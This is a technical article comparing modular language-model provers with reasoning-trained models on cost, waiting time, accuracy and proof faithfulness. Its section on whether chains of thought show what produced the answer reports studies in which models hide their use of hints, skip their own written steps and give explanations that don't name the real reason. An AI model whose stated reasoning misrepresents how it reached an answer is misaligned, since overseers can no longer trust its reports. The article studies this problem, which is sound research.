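Kazemi and colleagues report that LAMBADA needed 3.8 times fewer calls than SI on ProofWriter problems of depth 1 and 11.8 times fewer at depth 5. But when He and Roy ran both systems on ProofWriter with GPT-4o, they counted almost the same number, 19.4 for SI and 19.6 for LAMBADA. The two groups probably counted different things, so a call count is only useful with a definition of a call. He and Roy count a whole selection as one call. If Kazemi and colleagues had counted each selected premise as one call, SI's five rounds would have taken about 20 calls. LAMBADA, with 11.8 times fewer, would have taken fewer than two, which is impossible because its first fact check alone takes two. Kazemi and colleagues must have counted something closer to the 335 evaluations above, which would put LAMBADA at about 28.

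### Calls, tokens, waiting time and money

SI's 335 evaluations don't have to take longer than LAMBADA's 28 calls. The scores for one premise don't depend on each other, so a server can compute them all at once. Each step then takes three rounds of scoring and one of inference, so five steps take 20 rounds. LAMBADA has to wait for almost every call to finish before it can choose the next one, which Kazemi and colleagues list as a limitation. It could work on both of R3's subgoals at the same time, but if one failed, the calls made for the other would be wasted.

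Short calls also use less compute than long ones. *Compiler-Guided Adaptive Proof Search with Cross-Model Synergy on Context-Dependent Theorem Proving* (2026) describes a prover for formal mathematics that averages between 8.4 and more than 31 calls per theorem, depending on the project. In most of these calls, a judge compares two attempts and writes only a short verdict, so they use little compute.

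The price of a problem is roughly

```
price = new input tokens    × input price
      + cached input tokens × cached price
      + output tokens       × output price
```

Cached input is text at the start of a prompt that the provider processed in an earlier call. Modular provers repeat a lot of text because every call to a module includes the same worked examples and often the same theory.

Suppose an output token costs five times as much as a new input token, and a cached token a tenth as much. A pipeline makes five calls to each of four modules. Each call has 1,500 input tokens, of which 1,400 are the same every time, and 40 output tokens. A reasoning-trained model solves the same problem in one call, with 500 input tokens and 5,000 output tokens. In units of one new input token, the prices are:

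| Design | Input | Output | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline without caching | 30,000 | 4,000 | 34,000 |
| Pipeline with caching | 9,840 | 4,000 | 13,840 |
| Reasoning-trained model | 500 | 25,000 | 25,500 |

In this made-up case, caching determines which design is cheaper. A builder can benefit from it by putting the examples and the theory at the start of the prompt and the goal at the end, and by adding new inferences after the given premises.

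In the same example, the pipeline takes 18 seconds and the reasoning-trained model about 50, assuming 100 tokens per second and half a second of overhead per call. But if every module were a reasoning-trained model that wrote 5,000 tokens per call, the pipeline would take about 17 minutes, and its output alone would cost 500,000 units.

### Measured time and what it bought

FaiRR makes slightly more calls than iterative ProofWriter on "Anne is quiet". It uses three for each of the two inferences and one to stop, or seven in total, while ProofWriter uses six. FaiRR is still faster in practice, because its two selectors are classifiers that write no text and its composer reads only a rule and a few facts. Sanyal and colleagues timed both systems on ProofWriter's depth-5 development set. Iterative ProofWriter took about an hour at every depth, because it derives everything whatever the goal.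 FaiRR's time grew with each step:

| Proof depth | FaiRR's time in minutes | Speedup over ProofWriter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 8.4 times |
| 1 | 12 | 5.1 times |
| 2 | 17 | 3.6 times |
| 3 | 22 | 2.8 times |
| 4 | 28 | 2.2 times |

The average speedup was 3.5 times.

FaiRR's advantage could disappear if many goals share a theory. The development set has 10,190 questions about 482 theories, or about 21 per theory, and each theory has 9.1 conclusions on average. ProofWriter could list a theory's conclusions once, in about ten calls, and check every goal against that list, which is about half a call per question. FaiRR has to start again for each goal because its selectors take the goal as input.

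Yang and colleagues report that NLProofS took 4.4 seconds per EntailmentBank problem with search and 2.2 seconds without it. Writing the whole proof in one output took 1.9 seconds, so working step by step added little time. A search that used only the prover's scores took 3.3 seconds, which suggests that the verifier accounts for about a second of the full system's 4.4. Search produced only slightly more exact proofs on EntailmentBank, but many more on RuleTaker.

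Some savings cost almost nothing. LogicTree decides what to try first with an ordinary language-processing library, spaCy, which compares the words in two sentences:

```
overlap = 0.25 if they share a subject
        + 0.25 if they share a predicate
        + 0.5  if they share a subject–predicate pair
```

R3 (young, rough people are quiet) shares a predicate with the goal "Anne is quiet" and scores 0.25, while R4 (kind people are green) scores 0, so LogicTree would try R3 first. This ordering halved the average ProofWriter search to 23.5 steps. When a language model chose the order instead, the search averaged 30.6 steps, not counting the calls needed to choose it. The reduction was smaller on RobustLR, where word comparison cut the average from 19.7 steps to 13.8.

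Lee and Hwang report that on ProofWriter, LAMBADA costs 74 cents and takes almost five minutes per problem, while SymBa costs 9 cents and takes 14 seconds.

### Paying for speed with accuracy

Because FaiRR sometimes misses a necessary inference, it gave the right verdict on 96.6% of problems at depth 3, compared with 99.7% for iterative ProofWriter.

Sanyal and colleagues also limited both systems to a budget of 1, 3, 5, 7 or 10 conclusions per problem. FaiRR did better on small budgets at every depth they tested. With ten conclusions, ProofWriter caught up and sometimes did better, as one would expect, because the theories have 9.1 conclusions on average and ten is often enough to derive them all. FaiRR is therefore the better choice when the budget is much smaller than the number of conclusions, and ProofWriter when the budget covers them all.

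Dividing the number of calls by proof accuracy combines cost and accuracy in one figure. These averages come from He and Roy's experiments with GPT-4o on five datasets, and the last column is the quotient:

| System | Calls per problem | Proof accuracy (%) | Calls per correct proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree of thoughts | 15.7 | 83.1 | 18.9 |
| LogicTree | 20.3 | 95.6 | 21.2 |
| SI | 17.0 | 70.4 | 24.1 |
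| LAMBADA | 21.5 | 81.6 | 26.3 |

Tree of thoughts uses the fewest calls, but it produces the wrong proof or verdict four times as often as LogicTree. LogicTree uses 4.6 more calls per problem and gets 12.5 more problems right out of every hundred, so each additional correct proof takes about 37 extra calls. Those calls are worth making if a person would otherwise have to find and repair the error.

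Averages also hide hard problems. LogicTree averaged 9.5 calls on ParaRules but 45.6 on LogicNLI, which has large theories and many misleading paths.

### How errors multiply

If a proof needs ten calls, each is right 97% of the time, and errors are independent, all ten succeed in

```
0.97¹⁰ = 0.74
```

or 74% of cases. To reach 95%, each call would have to be right about 99.5% of the time. At 99.9% per call, ten calls succeed together 99% of the time and a hundred about 90%, so a more reliable model makes much longer proofs practical.

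But errors are rarely independent. If they all occur on the same difficult problems, all ten calls succeed up to 97% of the time. The figure drops to 70% if no two errors fall on the same problem. Measuring each module's accuracy separately therefore gives only a range for the whole pipeline, and finding the actual figure requires testing the pipeline itself.

The estimate doesn't hold for search, because the reasoner can take a wrong turn and still find a proof. Only the calls along some path to the goal have to be right. If the goal is unprovable, overlooking a rule does no harm, but each extra branch gives the model another chance to accept a false step and report a proof.

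With one attempt each, at 94% accuracy, three of LAMBADA's fact checks would all succeed about 83% of the time. A second attempt helps because the program first removes the fact it has already tried. Sending the same prompt again with no randomness would most likely repeat the mistake. Second attempts also use calls when there is no fact to find. In the search for "Anne is quiet", they account for four of the 19 calls and find nothing.

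A verifier's benefit depends on how many wrong steps it accepts. Suppose it accepts 95% of right steps, and the system replaces each rejected step with a fresh, independent attempt until one passes. For ten steps, this gives:

| Verifier | Accepted steps that are right | All ten right | Expected calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 74% | 10 |
| Accepts 10% of wrong steps | 99.7% | 97% | 22 |
| Accepts 90% of wrong steps | 97.2% | 75% | 21 |

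The good verifier makes the proof much more reliable but requires about twice as many calls. The poor one uses almost as many calls and barely improves reliability, as happens when a verifier makes the same misreadings as the prover.

### The token cost of long reasoning

Reasoning-trained models make few calls but write a lot of text in each. *Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) compared them with ordinary models on 500 of the hardest questions in the MATH benchmark. The reasoning models made far fewer errors, but cost 10 to 100 times as much per question and took up to 10 times as long. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026), which analyzes 151 runs on seven benchmarks, finds that the extra tokens help more on tasks that require one inference after another than on tasks that mainly require recall. Building a proof requires one inference after another, so the extra tokens may be better value here than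 on the average task.

The length of the reasoning doesn't always match the difficulty of the problem. *OEIS-Equiv* (2026) asks models to prove that two programs are equivalent. A one-line proof script is enough for 21 of its tasks. At maximum reasoning effort, the models' median output on these tasks ranged from 36,700 to 71,000 tokens, and no model proved most of them. LAMBADA used about 22,000 input and output tokens per ProofWriter problem in Lee and Hwang's test. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison, but a single call can use more tokens than a whole pipeline.

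Using more tokens doesn't always make a run more expensive either. *TLA-Verus* (2026), a test of proofs about how systems behave over time, found no correlation across models between how much a model reasoned and how much the run cost. The models that reasoned most were neither the most expensive nor the most accurate.

Few studies compare how much computation the two designs use on the same theories. He and Roy compared LogicTree's accuracy with that of o1-mini and o3-mini, but left both models out of the step counts because their reasoning was hidden. The closest evidence comes from formal mathematics. *Prover Agent* (2025) describes a modular system that makes 344 model calls per problem, 260 of them to the model that writes proofs. With DeepSeek-Prover-V2 in that role, the system solved more problems than the same prover did alone with 1,024 or even 8,192 calls. The paper uses the number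 of calls as a measure of total tokens because every call has the same maximum length. But calls can use fewer tokens than the maximum, so the actual saving in tokens could be larger or smaller than the saving in calls.

A builder can also combine the two designs by having current reasoning-trained models write proofs that a solver checks. *Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs* (2026) reports such an experiment with GPT-6.1 Sol, Opus 5.5 and other models. Its 35,287 calls averaged 7,000 input and 11,100 output tokens and cost about $3,900 in total, or 11 cents each. At that rate, a 20-call pipeline would cost $2.20 per problem. A builder can reduce this cost by saving such models for the hard modules and turning down the reasoning effort for the rest.

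### Falling prices

These dollar figures go out of date quickly. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, a summary of research by Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls 13-fold a year. In January 2025, it cost about 30 cents per question to score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science. Just under 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents, a drop of about 90-fold a year, which is much steeper than the average. The rate also varies by task. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites an earlier estimate that the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark and 3.23-fold on another. None of these figures is for proofs from a given theory.

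If all token prices fall by the same factor, both designs become cheaper and the ratio between them stays the same. Other savings also help both:

- caching a theory that many goals share
- removing irrelevant premises with a cheap program before any model reads them
- sending easy problems to a smaller model
- stopping as soon as a proof passes its check

Caching subgoals, ordering rules and using small models for the easy modules help only the pipeline, while limiting reasoning length mostly helps the reasoning-trained model.

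Lower prices don't make dependent calls faster or a wrong proof less harmful. If prices fell 13-fold in a year, LAMBADA's cost would fall from 74 cents to less than 6, but a person would still need just as long to review the result. As tokens get cheaper, it makes sense to use more of them for retries and verification.

### Drawing up a budget

1. *Run a sample.* Choose about 50 real problems, including some that have no proof, because those often take the longest search. For each module, record the number of calls, the new, cached and output tokens, and the time.
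2. *Find the longest chain of dependent calls.* Multiply its length by the average time per call to estimate the wait. Extra hardware can't shorten this chain.
3. *Calculate the price per problem* with the formula above and the provider's current prices. For fine-tuned modules, add a share of the training cost. FaiRR took about 20 hours to train on one GPU, which is negligible over a million problems but substantial over a hundred.
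4. *Measure proof accuracy for the whole pipeline.* If it is well below what the modules' separate accuracies predict, look for bad inputs passing from one module to the next.
5. *Add the cost of errors.* If a problem costs 10 cents to run, 5% of proofs are wrong and each wrong proof costs $20 to put right, the real price is $1.10. Halving the error rate would then be worth up to 50 cents more per problem.
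6. *Set a limit for each problem.* Base it on the expensive cases instead of the average. *ProofSketch* (2025), a system tested on ProofWriter problems, reports the 95th percentile of token use alongside the mean. When a search reaches the limit, the system should report "budget exhausted" instead of "unknown".
7. *Run a single-call baseline* on the same sample, with the same proof checks and the same cost of errors. Repeat the comparison whenever the model or its price changes.

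## Choosing between a modular prover and a reasoning-trained model

Researchers built modular provers because the language models of 2022 rarely found a long proof in a single attempt. A reasoning-trained model can now try premises, backtrack and recheck its steps within one output, without separate modules.

Some people conclude that modular pipelines are obsolete. Others hold that they are still necessary where the proof must be faithful, meaning that it is what produced the answer. A middle position is that only the checking was worth keeping, and that one strong model with an external checker is enough. The disagreement is partly about what a prover is for, since a system can give accurate answers without faithful proofs.

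### GPT-4o in a framework against o1-mini and o3-mini

The most direct comparison dates from 2025, when He and Roy tested LogicTree against two reasoning-trained models working alone. GPT-4o in LogicTree beat o1-mini by 11.1 points and o3-mini by 7.6, which implies these averages:

| System | Proof accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o in LogicTree | 95.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B in LogicTree | 93.2 |
| o3-mini alone | 88.0 |
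| o1-mini alone | 84.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini in LogicTree | 75.7 |
| GPT-4o with chain of thought | 72.0 |

A good framework made an ordinary model better than a reasoning-trained one, but only if the ordinary model was strong enough. GPT-4o-mini did worse than both o1-mini and o3-mini, even with LogicTree's search and store of derived facts.

The comparison wasn't quite even. LogicTree's modules had worked examples from each dataset's training set, while the reasoning-trained models had one prompt for all five datasets. He and Roy also couldn't measure how much hidden reasoning those models did, so nobody knows which side used more computation. Above all, o1-mini and o3-mini were small models even then, and far better ones have since replaced them. The result shows that LogicTree was a good way to use GPT-4o in 2025, but it is weak evidence about whether anyone needs LogicTree now.

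### The case that one long call is enough

The best evidence for obsolescence comes from models tested with and without long reasoning. Wu and colleagues did this in LogicGraph, whose problems need about six steps on average. These are the percentages of problems for which each model wrote at least one valid proof:

| Model | Without long reasoning | With long reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 29.6 | 91.2 |
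| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 61.0 | 88.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53.1 | 61.7 |

Two of the three models used long reasoning to build proofs, as a modular pipeline is meant to do, and Prover9 confirmed those proofs. Gemini 3 Pro reached 96.1% without a pipeline.

Outside help also tends to matter less as models improve. In *PROOF-R1*'s tests, pipelines with many calls had only a slight edge in answer accuracy once the model was Qwen3-8B. The trend is clearer in *Neuro-Symbolic Software Verification* (2026), which covers a different field, proving that programs behave correctly. On 323 problems that needed more than the basic tools, adding a stage of symbolic candidates gained 36 solutions for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, 15 for GPT-OSS-20B and none for GPT-OSS-120B, which found the same candidates by itself.

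Models can learn to do even selection, the hard part for SI, internally. To prove that Anne is quiet from the fact that she is kind, a model has to recognize that "young" leads toward the goal and "green" doesn't. The lookahead is the number of steps it must search ahead to know this. Huang, Nickell and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit*, trained models to name the right next step without writing any reasoning first. They began with short lookaheads and gradually increased them. The small Qwen3-0.6B got 98% of problems right with lookaheads of up to 256, compared with 45% when it trained on the full range from the start. On ProofWriter, a slightly larger model scored 14.3 points higher with gradual training than with ordinary training that used the same computation.

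Progress did slow, though, in a way that suggests each model has a ceiling, which is the "limit" in the title. For three sizes of the Pythia model, from 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the estimated ceilings were lookaheads of 51, 82 and 235. Those are well beyond anything in ProofWriter, so they matter only for much larger theories.

Many real problems may be small enough for a reasoning-trained model. In *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't*, Rameshkumar, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured the complexity of real knowledge graphs, interaction graphs and collections of proofs. Most examples fell within the range that the reasoning-trained models of 2025 could handle, but the rest formed a long tail of much harder cases.

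### Where current models still fail

PrOntoQA is no longer much of a test. Canoğlu and Qara ran five models from 2025 and 2026 with reasoning turned on, and the table shows the average percentage of correct verdicts. "Translation" means converting the whole theory into logic for Prover9.

| Test set | Verdict only | Short explanation, then verdict | Translation | Canoğlu and Qara's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
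| PrOntoQA, five steps | 95.2 | 99.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| ProofWriter, one to five steps | 83.2 | 87.0 | 97.2 | 96.8 |
| FOLIO, written by experts | 80.0 | 80.9 | 77.5 | 88.4 |
| ProverQA, six to nine steps | 65.4 | 65.0 | 71.5 | 78.8 |

Scores on ProofWriter varied widely around the average. GPT-5 Nano got 96.4% right when asked only for the verdict, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite got 53.3%. The table gives a fair idea of the accuracy a builder gets from a single low-cost call, which isn't good enough on ProverQA. It is a poor guide to what the best models can do, because the models tested are cheap and one of them, Grok 4.3, ran at low reasoning effort.

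The models mostly failed by stopping too soon. When Canoğlu and Qara asked for a full proof tree, the models answered "unknown" on 47.4% of the ProverQA problems that had a definite answer. They seldom gave the opposite verdict. Most steps in the abandoned proofs were valid, but those proofs were only about half as long as the successful ones. FaiRR's rule selector also stopped too soon. A backward search that tries every rule before stopping would avoid this problem.

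Stronger models also fail on much deeper proofs. *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (Al-Negheimish, Ilieva and Kim, 2026) presents 2,400 problems with depths from 0 to 22. Each predicate has exactly one rule, so the model never has to choose between rules. The deep problems also contain no distractors, because the proof needs every rule and fact in the program. The model only has to keep following the rules and track where it is in the proof.

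Most of the eight reasoning-trained models were close to guessing beyond depth 10. Claude Opus 4.7 did well up to depth 12, but its accuracy fell sharply between depths 14 and 16. GPT-5.5 was the best and held up until depth 16, but at depth 20 it got only 67% right, compared with 50% for guessing. Several models increasingly answered that the goal was unprovable, whether it was or not.

Depth and length both contributed to this. At depth 22 the median problem has about 2,400 rules and 6,400 facts and takes up 62,000 tokens. To separate the two causes, Al-Negheimish and colleagues gave four open models goals of different depths within programs of the same length, about 2,600 tokens:

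| Depth | Short program: correct (%) | 2,600-token program: correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.1 | 85.5 |
| 4 | 97.8 | 77.3 |
| 8 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| 10 | 69.8 | 68.3 |

At depth 0 the model only has to look up whether a fact is in the list, yet the longer program lowered the score by almost 14 points. At depth 10 the two columns are close because the original programs were already about that long. One of the four models has only 4 billion parameters, which pulls the averages down. Still, theories of this length are common in practice, and removing irrelevant premises before the model reads them looks worthwhile even for a model that reasons at length.

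These problems use Prolog notation, so the models did not have to translate or interpret English. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 came out in April 2026, and their successors may well handle harder problems before collapsing. Rameshkumar and colleagues had found the same kind of collapse a year earlier in problems written in plain sentences. The accuracy of the models they tested, including o3 and DeepSeek-R1, dropped abruptly once the required lookahead was large enough. Newer models still seem to collapse, but on harder problems.

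A language model pipeline wouldn't necessarily do better on a proof this large. If it made one call for each of 2,400 necessary rules, and each call had an independent 99.9% chance of being right, it would get every call right in only about 9% of proofs. An ordinary Prolog interpreter took half a second on the largest programs and made no mistakes. For large theories with regular wording, a solver is therefore the better alternative to a reasoning-trained model.

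### Proofs in a minimal formal language

A model can guess the correct verdict even on a deep problem, so Arkoudas and Batzoglou score proofs. Most tasks in their benchmark, ProofGrid, use a language called NDL. It is a stripped-down form of natural deduction, the textbook style of proof in which a writer may assume something temporarily, derive a consequence and then discharge the assumption. NDL's definition is short enough for a model to learn from a prompt, and a program can check the model's proofs. The statements are abstract symbols, so background knowledge doesn't help.

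ProofGrid's 15 tasks cover four activities: writing proofs, checking them, restoring hidden parts, and filling gaps. A few tasks use equations instead of NDL. The researchers tested 24 models released since late 2024. Their checker overlooks small slips of notation, such as a misplaced symbol, and reports the first real error.

The scores separate models that look alike on a popular mathematics test:

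| Model | MATH-500 (%) | Writing simple propositional proofs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 87.6 | 35 |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 91.5 | 49 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.0 | 94 |

On a harder proof-writing task, o3 scored 22% and o4-mini scored 6%, even though o4-mini's reported score on the 2025 AIME was 99.5%. A high score in competition mathematics is therefore poor evidence that a model can write a formal proof from unfamiliar premises.

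Arkoudas and Batzoglou call recent progress strikingly rapid. The best models now do well on several of the basic tasks. But the hardest tasks remain far from solved, especially those that require tracking many combinations at once or building a proof from very small steps. They think current models are often surprisingly good at choosing a proof strategy but unreliable at carrying it out.

That is almost the reverse of 2022, when selection was the bottleneck. Both findings can be right, because drawing an inference from template sentences is much easier than applying a formal rule exactly. Canoğlu and Qara's results fit the 2022 pattern better, since the steps in English are valid but the proofs are incomplete. A builder should find out which fault their model has before adding a module to fix it.

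The models can't reliably check their own work. Many were overconfident about their answers to the equation tasks, and even the strongest models did poorly on the Epistemic Stability Index, which measures how consistently a model judges the same inferences inside and outside a proof.

### Does the chain of thought show what produced the answer?

The long record a reasoning-trained model produces is not necessarily a proof of its answer. Researchers usually test whether the record reflects the model's actual reasoning by putting a hint in the prompt and looking for answers that change because of it. If the model follows the hint, the hint should appear in an accurate record.

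*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that reasoning-trained models disclosed their use of hints in only 1–20% of cases. It also cites *Lie to Me* (2026), which scored the faithfulness of 12 open models with 7 billion to 685 billion parameters. Scores ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and training method predicted them better than model size did. A third cited study found that reinforcement learning on correct answers lowered faithfulness by 10 to 14 points while accuracy held steady.

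However, *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) notes earlier findings that reasoning-trained models are more faithful than ordinary ones, though far from perfect. The paper's own test inserts an error into the chain and checks whether the rest of the output follows it. This is more relevant to a proof than checking whether a model mentions a hint, because a model can use every step it writes and still fail to mention one.

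Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, examined the internal concepts of five models. They identified those active both when a model answered directly and when it reasoned in writing, removed them, and measured how much the probability of the answer fell. Some concepts that affected the answer never appeared in the written reasoning.

For deduction specifically, Al-Negheimish and colleagues have more direct evidence. They made each unprovable goal by altering one fact that the proof needed, so a sound explanation has to name that fact. At depth 22, GPT-5.5 correctly called 84 goals unprovable. Its explanations divide as follows:

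| Explanation | Number |
|---|---|
| Names the fact that is really missing | 34 |
| Blames another statement, which is in fact provable | 21 |
| Vague or incomplete | 15 |
| None, only the answer | 14 |

At this depth, a correct answer of "unprovable" usually lacked a correct reason. DeepSeek-V4-Pro named the right fact in only 11% of its 91 correct "unprovable" answers. GPT-5.5 itself sorted the answers, and 10% were checked by hand. OpenAI publishes only summaries of GPT-5.5's reasoning, so its full chains might look better, but DeepSeek's chains are public and look worse.

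### How a model learns to ignore its own steps

Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, reproduced the problem in a setting small enough to control. They trained small transformers from scratch on two million arithmetic problems with a single written step between question and answer:

```
2 × 9 − 19   →   18 − 19   →   96
```

The arithmetic wraps around at 97, so −1 becomes 96. In some examples, a random number replaced a number in the question or the 18 in the middle step, but the final answer stayed the same.

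After training, the middle step was altered to see whether the answer changed. If 18 − 19 becomes 50 − 19, a model that reasons from its written step should answer 31, while one that ignores the step and works from the question will still answer 96.

When few of the middle steps in the training data were corrupt, the models answered from the middle step, although in clean data the question determines the answer equally well. The researchers attribute this to training favoring the simpler rule, since answering from the middle step takes one operation and answering from the question takes two. Above a critical level of corruption, the models ignored the middle step because the question predicted the answer more reliably.

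At moderate levels, a single model first learned to use the step, then its answers became less certain as the question and the step conflicted, and finally it skipped the step. Harder questions, with three operations instead of two, made skipping less common.

These transformers are tiny, their chain has one step, and they were trained without reinforcement learning, so the critical level won't carry over to a commercial model, but the mechanism might. If the written steps in the training data are often wrong while the answers are right, a model does better by relying less on the steps. The result for harder questions also supports Viteri and colleagues' argument that a model has to use its text when it can't solve the problem directly.

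### When the proof has to be the cause

The strongest argument for keeping a pipeline is the evidence that Selection-Inference (SI) depends on the premises it is given. Its modules can't use information they never receive, whatever they learned in training, so SI's accuracy fell when the premises were removed. A longer chain of thought doesn't guarantee that a model depends on the premises in this way.

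The guarantee still holds if each module is a reasoning-trained model. The selector may generate thousands of reasoning tokens and reach the final answer in its hidden reasoning, but the inference module still receives only the selected sentences. The inference module's hidden reasoning may also be unfaithful, but this matters less because anyone can check whether its one short conclusion follows from those few sentences.

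This kind of faithfulness is worth the trade-offs when someone will act on the trace as well as the verdict. For example, they might correct a wrong inference and rerun the later steps, or predict how the system will treat the next insurance claim.

*CASE* (2026) applies a similar restriction to a single model by blocking its attention from the instruction to the answer, so that the answer has to draw on the written reasoning. It also trains the model on altered chains and misleading instructions. On three models and four benchmarks, the method improved measured faithfulness by an average of 37% relative to the strongest alternatives, with competitive accuracy. Like a halter, the block applies only at the last stage. The model still reads the whole question while it writes the reasoning, so it can choose an answer first and then write reasoning to support it.

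### One model and an external checker

If the user needs a correct conclusion but not a record of how the model reached it, a checker is enough. In Canoğlu and Qara's method, for example, one model writes a complete proof and a verdict. A language model then translates each step separately for Prover9, which tests whether the step follows from the premises it cites. The method keeps a verdict of "proved" or "disproved". If the verdict is "unknown", Prover9 tries to prove the goal, and then its negation, from the theory and the steps that passed.

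This targets the early stopping described above. Across all four datasets, it corrected 326 wrong verdicts and made 19 correct ones wrong. With unchecked steps also allowed, it made 89 correct ones wrong. Most of the improvement came from running Prover9 on the original theory. The checked steps brought further gains on FOLIO and ProverQA, where translating everything at once is harder.

A low share of passing steps is also a useful warning that the model's answer may be wrong. On ProofWriter, the model's own verdict was right 91.3% of the time when every step passed and 65.5% when only some did. The difference was smaller on ProverQA (65.3% and 57.1%) because a proof can consist of valid steps and still end before reaching the conclusion.

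Translation into formulas remains the weak point. Of the 52 changes that led to a wrong verdict, 41 came from contradictory formulas, from which a prover can prove anything. One cause of the contradictions was reading "either … or" as allowing both. The method also keeps definite verdicts even if every step behind them fails. This is sensible for accuracy, since overruling them did slightly more harm than good, but it means the method certifies only some of its answers. A user who needs a certificate for every answer would need to accept only verdicts the prover has derived.

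Chen and colleagues' VeriLogic uses Lean both in training and to repair proofs. It beat the best alternative by 1.8 points with Qwen3-8B and 6.4 points with Qwen3-4B, which suggests that smaller models benefit more.

This approach is more advanced in formal mathematics, where HERMES and Prover Agent both let a language model propose steps and a proof assistant accept or reject them. Success there doesn't transfer directly to plain sentences. A mathematician can usually state a theorem formally and inspect that statement once, and the checker then verifies the proof. A contract or a set of eligibility rules may require translating hundreds of sentences, and someone has to inspect each translation.

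### A decision table

The pipelines of 2022 and 2023 are obsolete as a way to get right verdicts on short, simply worded problems. For other work, the choice depends on four things:

| Theory | Need for an audit | Cost of an error | Budget | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to about 20 sentences, five steps or fewer | none | low | small | one call to a cheap reasoning-trained model, with occasional checks by hand |
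| Up to about 20 sentences, more than five steps | someone must be able to check the conclusion | moderate to high | medium | a strong reasoning-trained model that lists its steps, with a solver checking each one |
| Any size that the budget allows | the trace must have produced the answer | high | large | a modular prover with restricted inputs and a check on every step |
| Hundreds of regularly worded rules | any | any | small per goal, after one careful translation | a solver, with a language model only for translation |
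| Hundreds of freely worded rules | someone must be able to check the conclusion | high | large | translation on demand, as in SymBa, with a person reviewing the sentences used |
| A short argument that relies on common knowledge | someone must be able to follow it | moderate | medium | steps in English with a verifier, because a solver will miss unstated facts |

The boundaries at 20 sentences and five steps are rough. They are based on where the cheap models in Canoğlu and Qara's tests began to fail, and will be different for stronger models. In every row, an answer of "unknown" still needs its own evidence, such as countermodels.

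If the recommended design is too expensive, narrowing the task is better than dropping the proof check. For high-stakes decisions, a system that answers half the questions with checked proofs and passes the rest to a person is more useful than one that answers them all with an unknown error rate.

### The comparison nobody has run

None of these studies compares a modular prover with a reasoning-trained model at equal computation. Canoğlu and Qara came closest by using the same models throughout, but their method adds a translation for every step (4.4 steps per problem on average), while the single call gets no extra computation. Their method's lead might shrink if the single call were repeated until it had used as many tokens.

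A fair test would use one current model for everything and compare four designs:

1. one long call
2. several long calls, keeping the first proof that passes a checker
3. a modular prover with the same checker
4. one call in which the model can write formulas and run a solver

Each design would get the same budgets, for example 2,000, 10,000 and 50,000 tokens per problem, including hidden reasoning and failed attempts. The theories should be new and written in English, with proof depths of 5, 10 and 20 and few, some or many distractors. A third of the goals should be undetermined. A program could score proof accuracy using formulas that the systems never see. Running each problem again without a necessary premise would test whether the answer depends on the theory.

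If several long calls with a checker matched the modular prover at every budget, the modules' only remaining advantage would be control over what each one reads. If the modular prover did better only at depth 20, its value would lie in search. With 100 problems for each combination of depth and distractors, the four designs would use at most 180 million tokens at the largest budget, which would cost less than $2,000 at the average price in the equivalence-proof experiment with GPT-6.1 Sol and other models.
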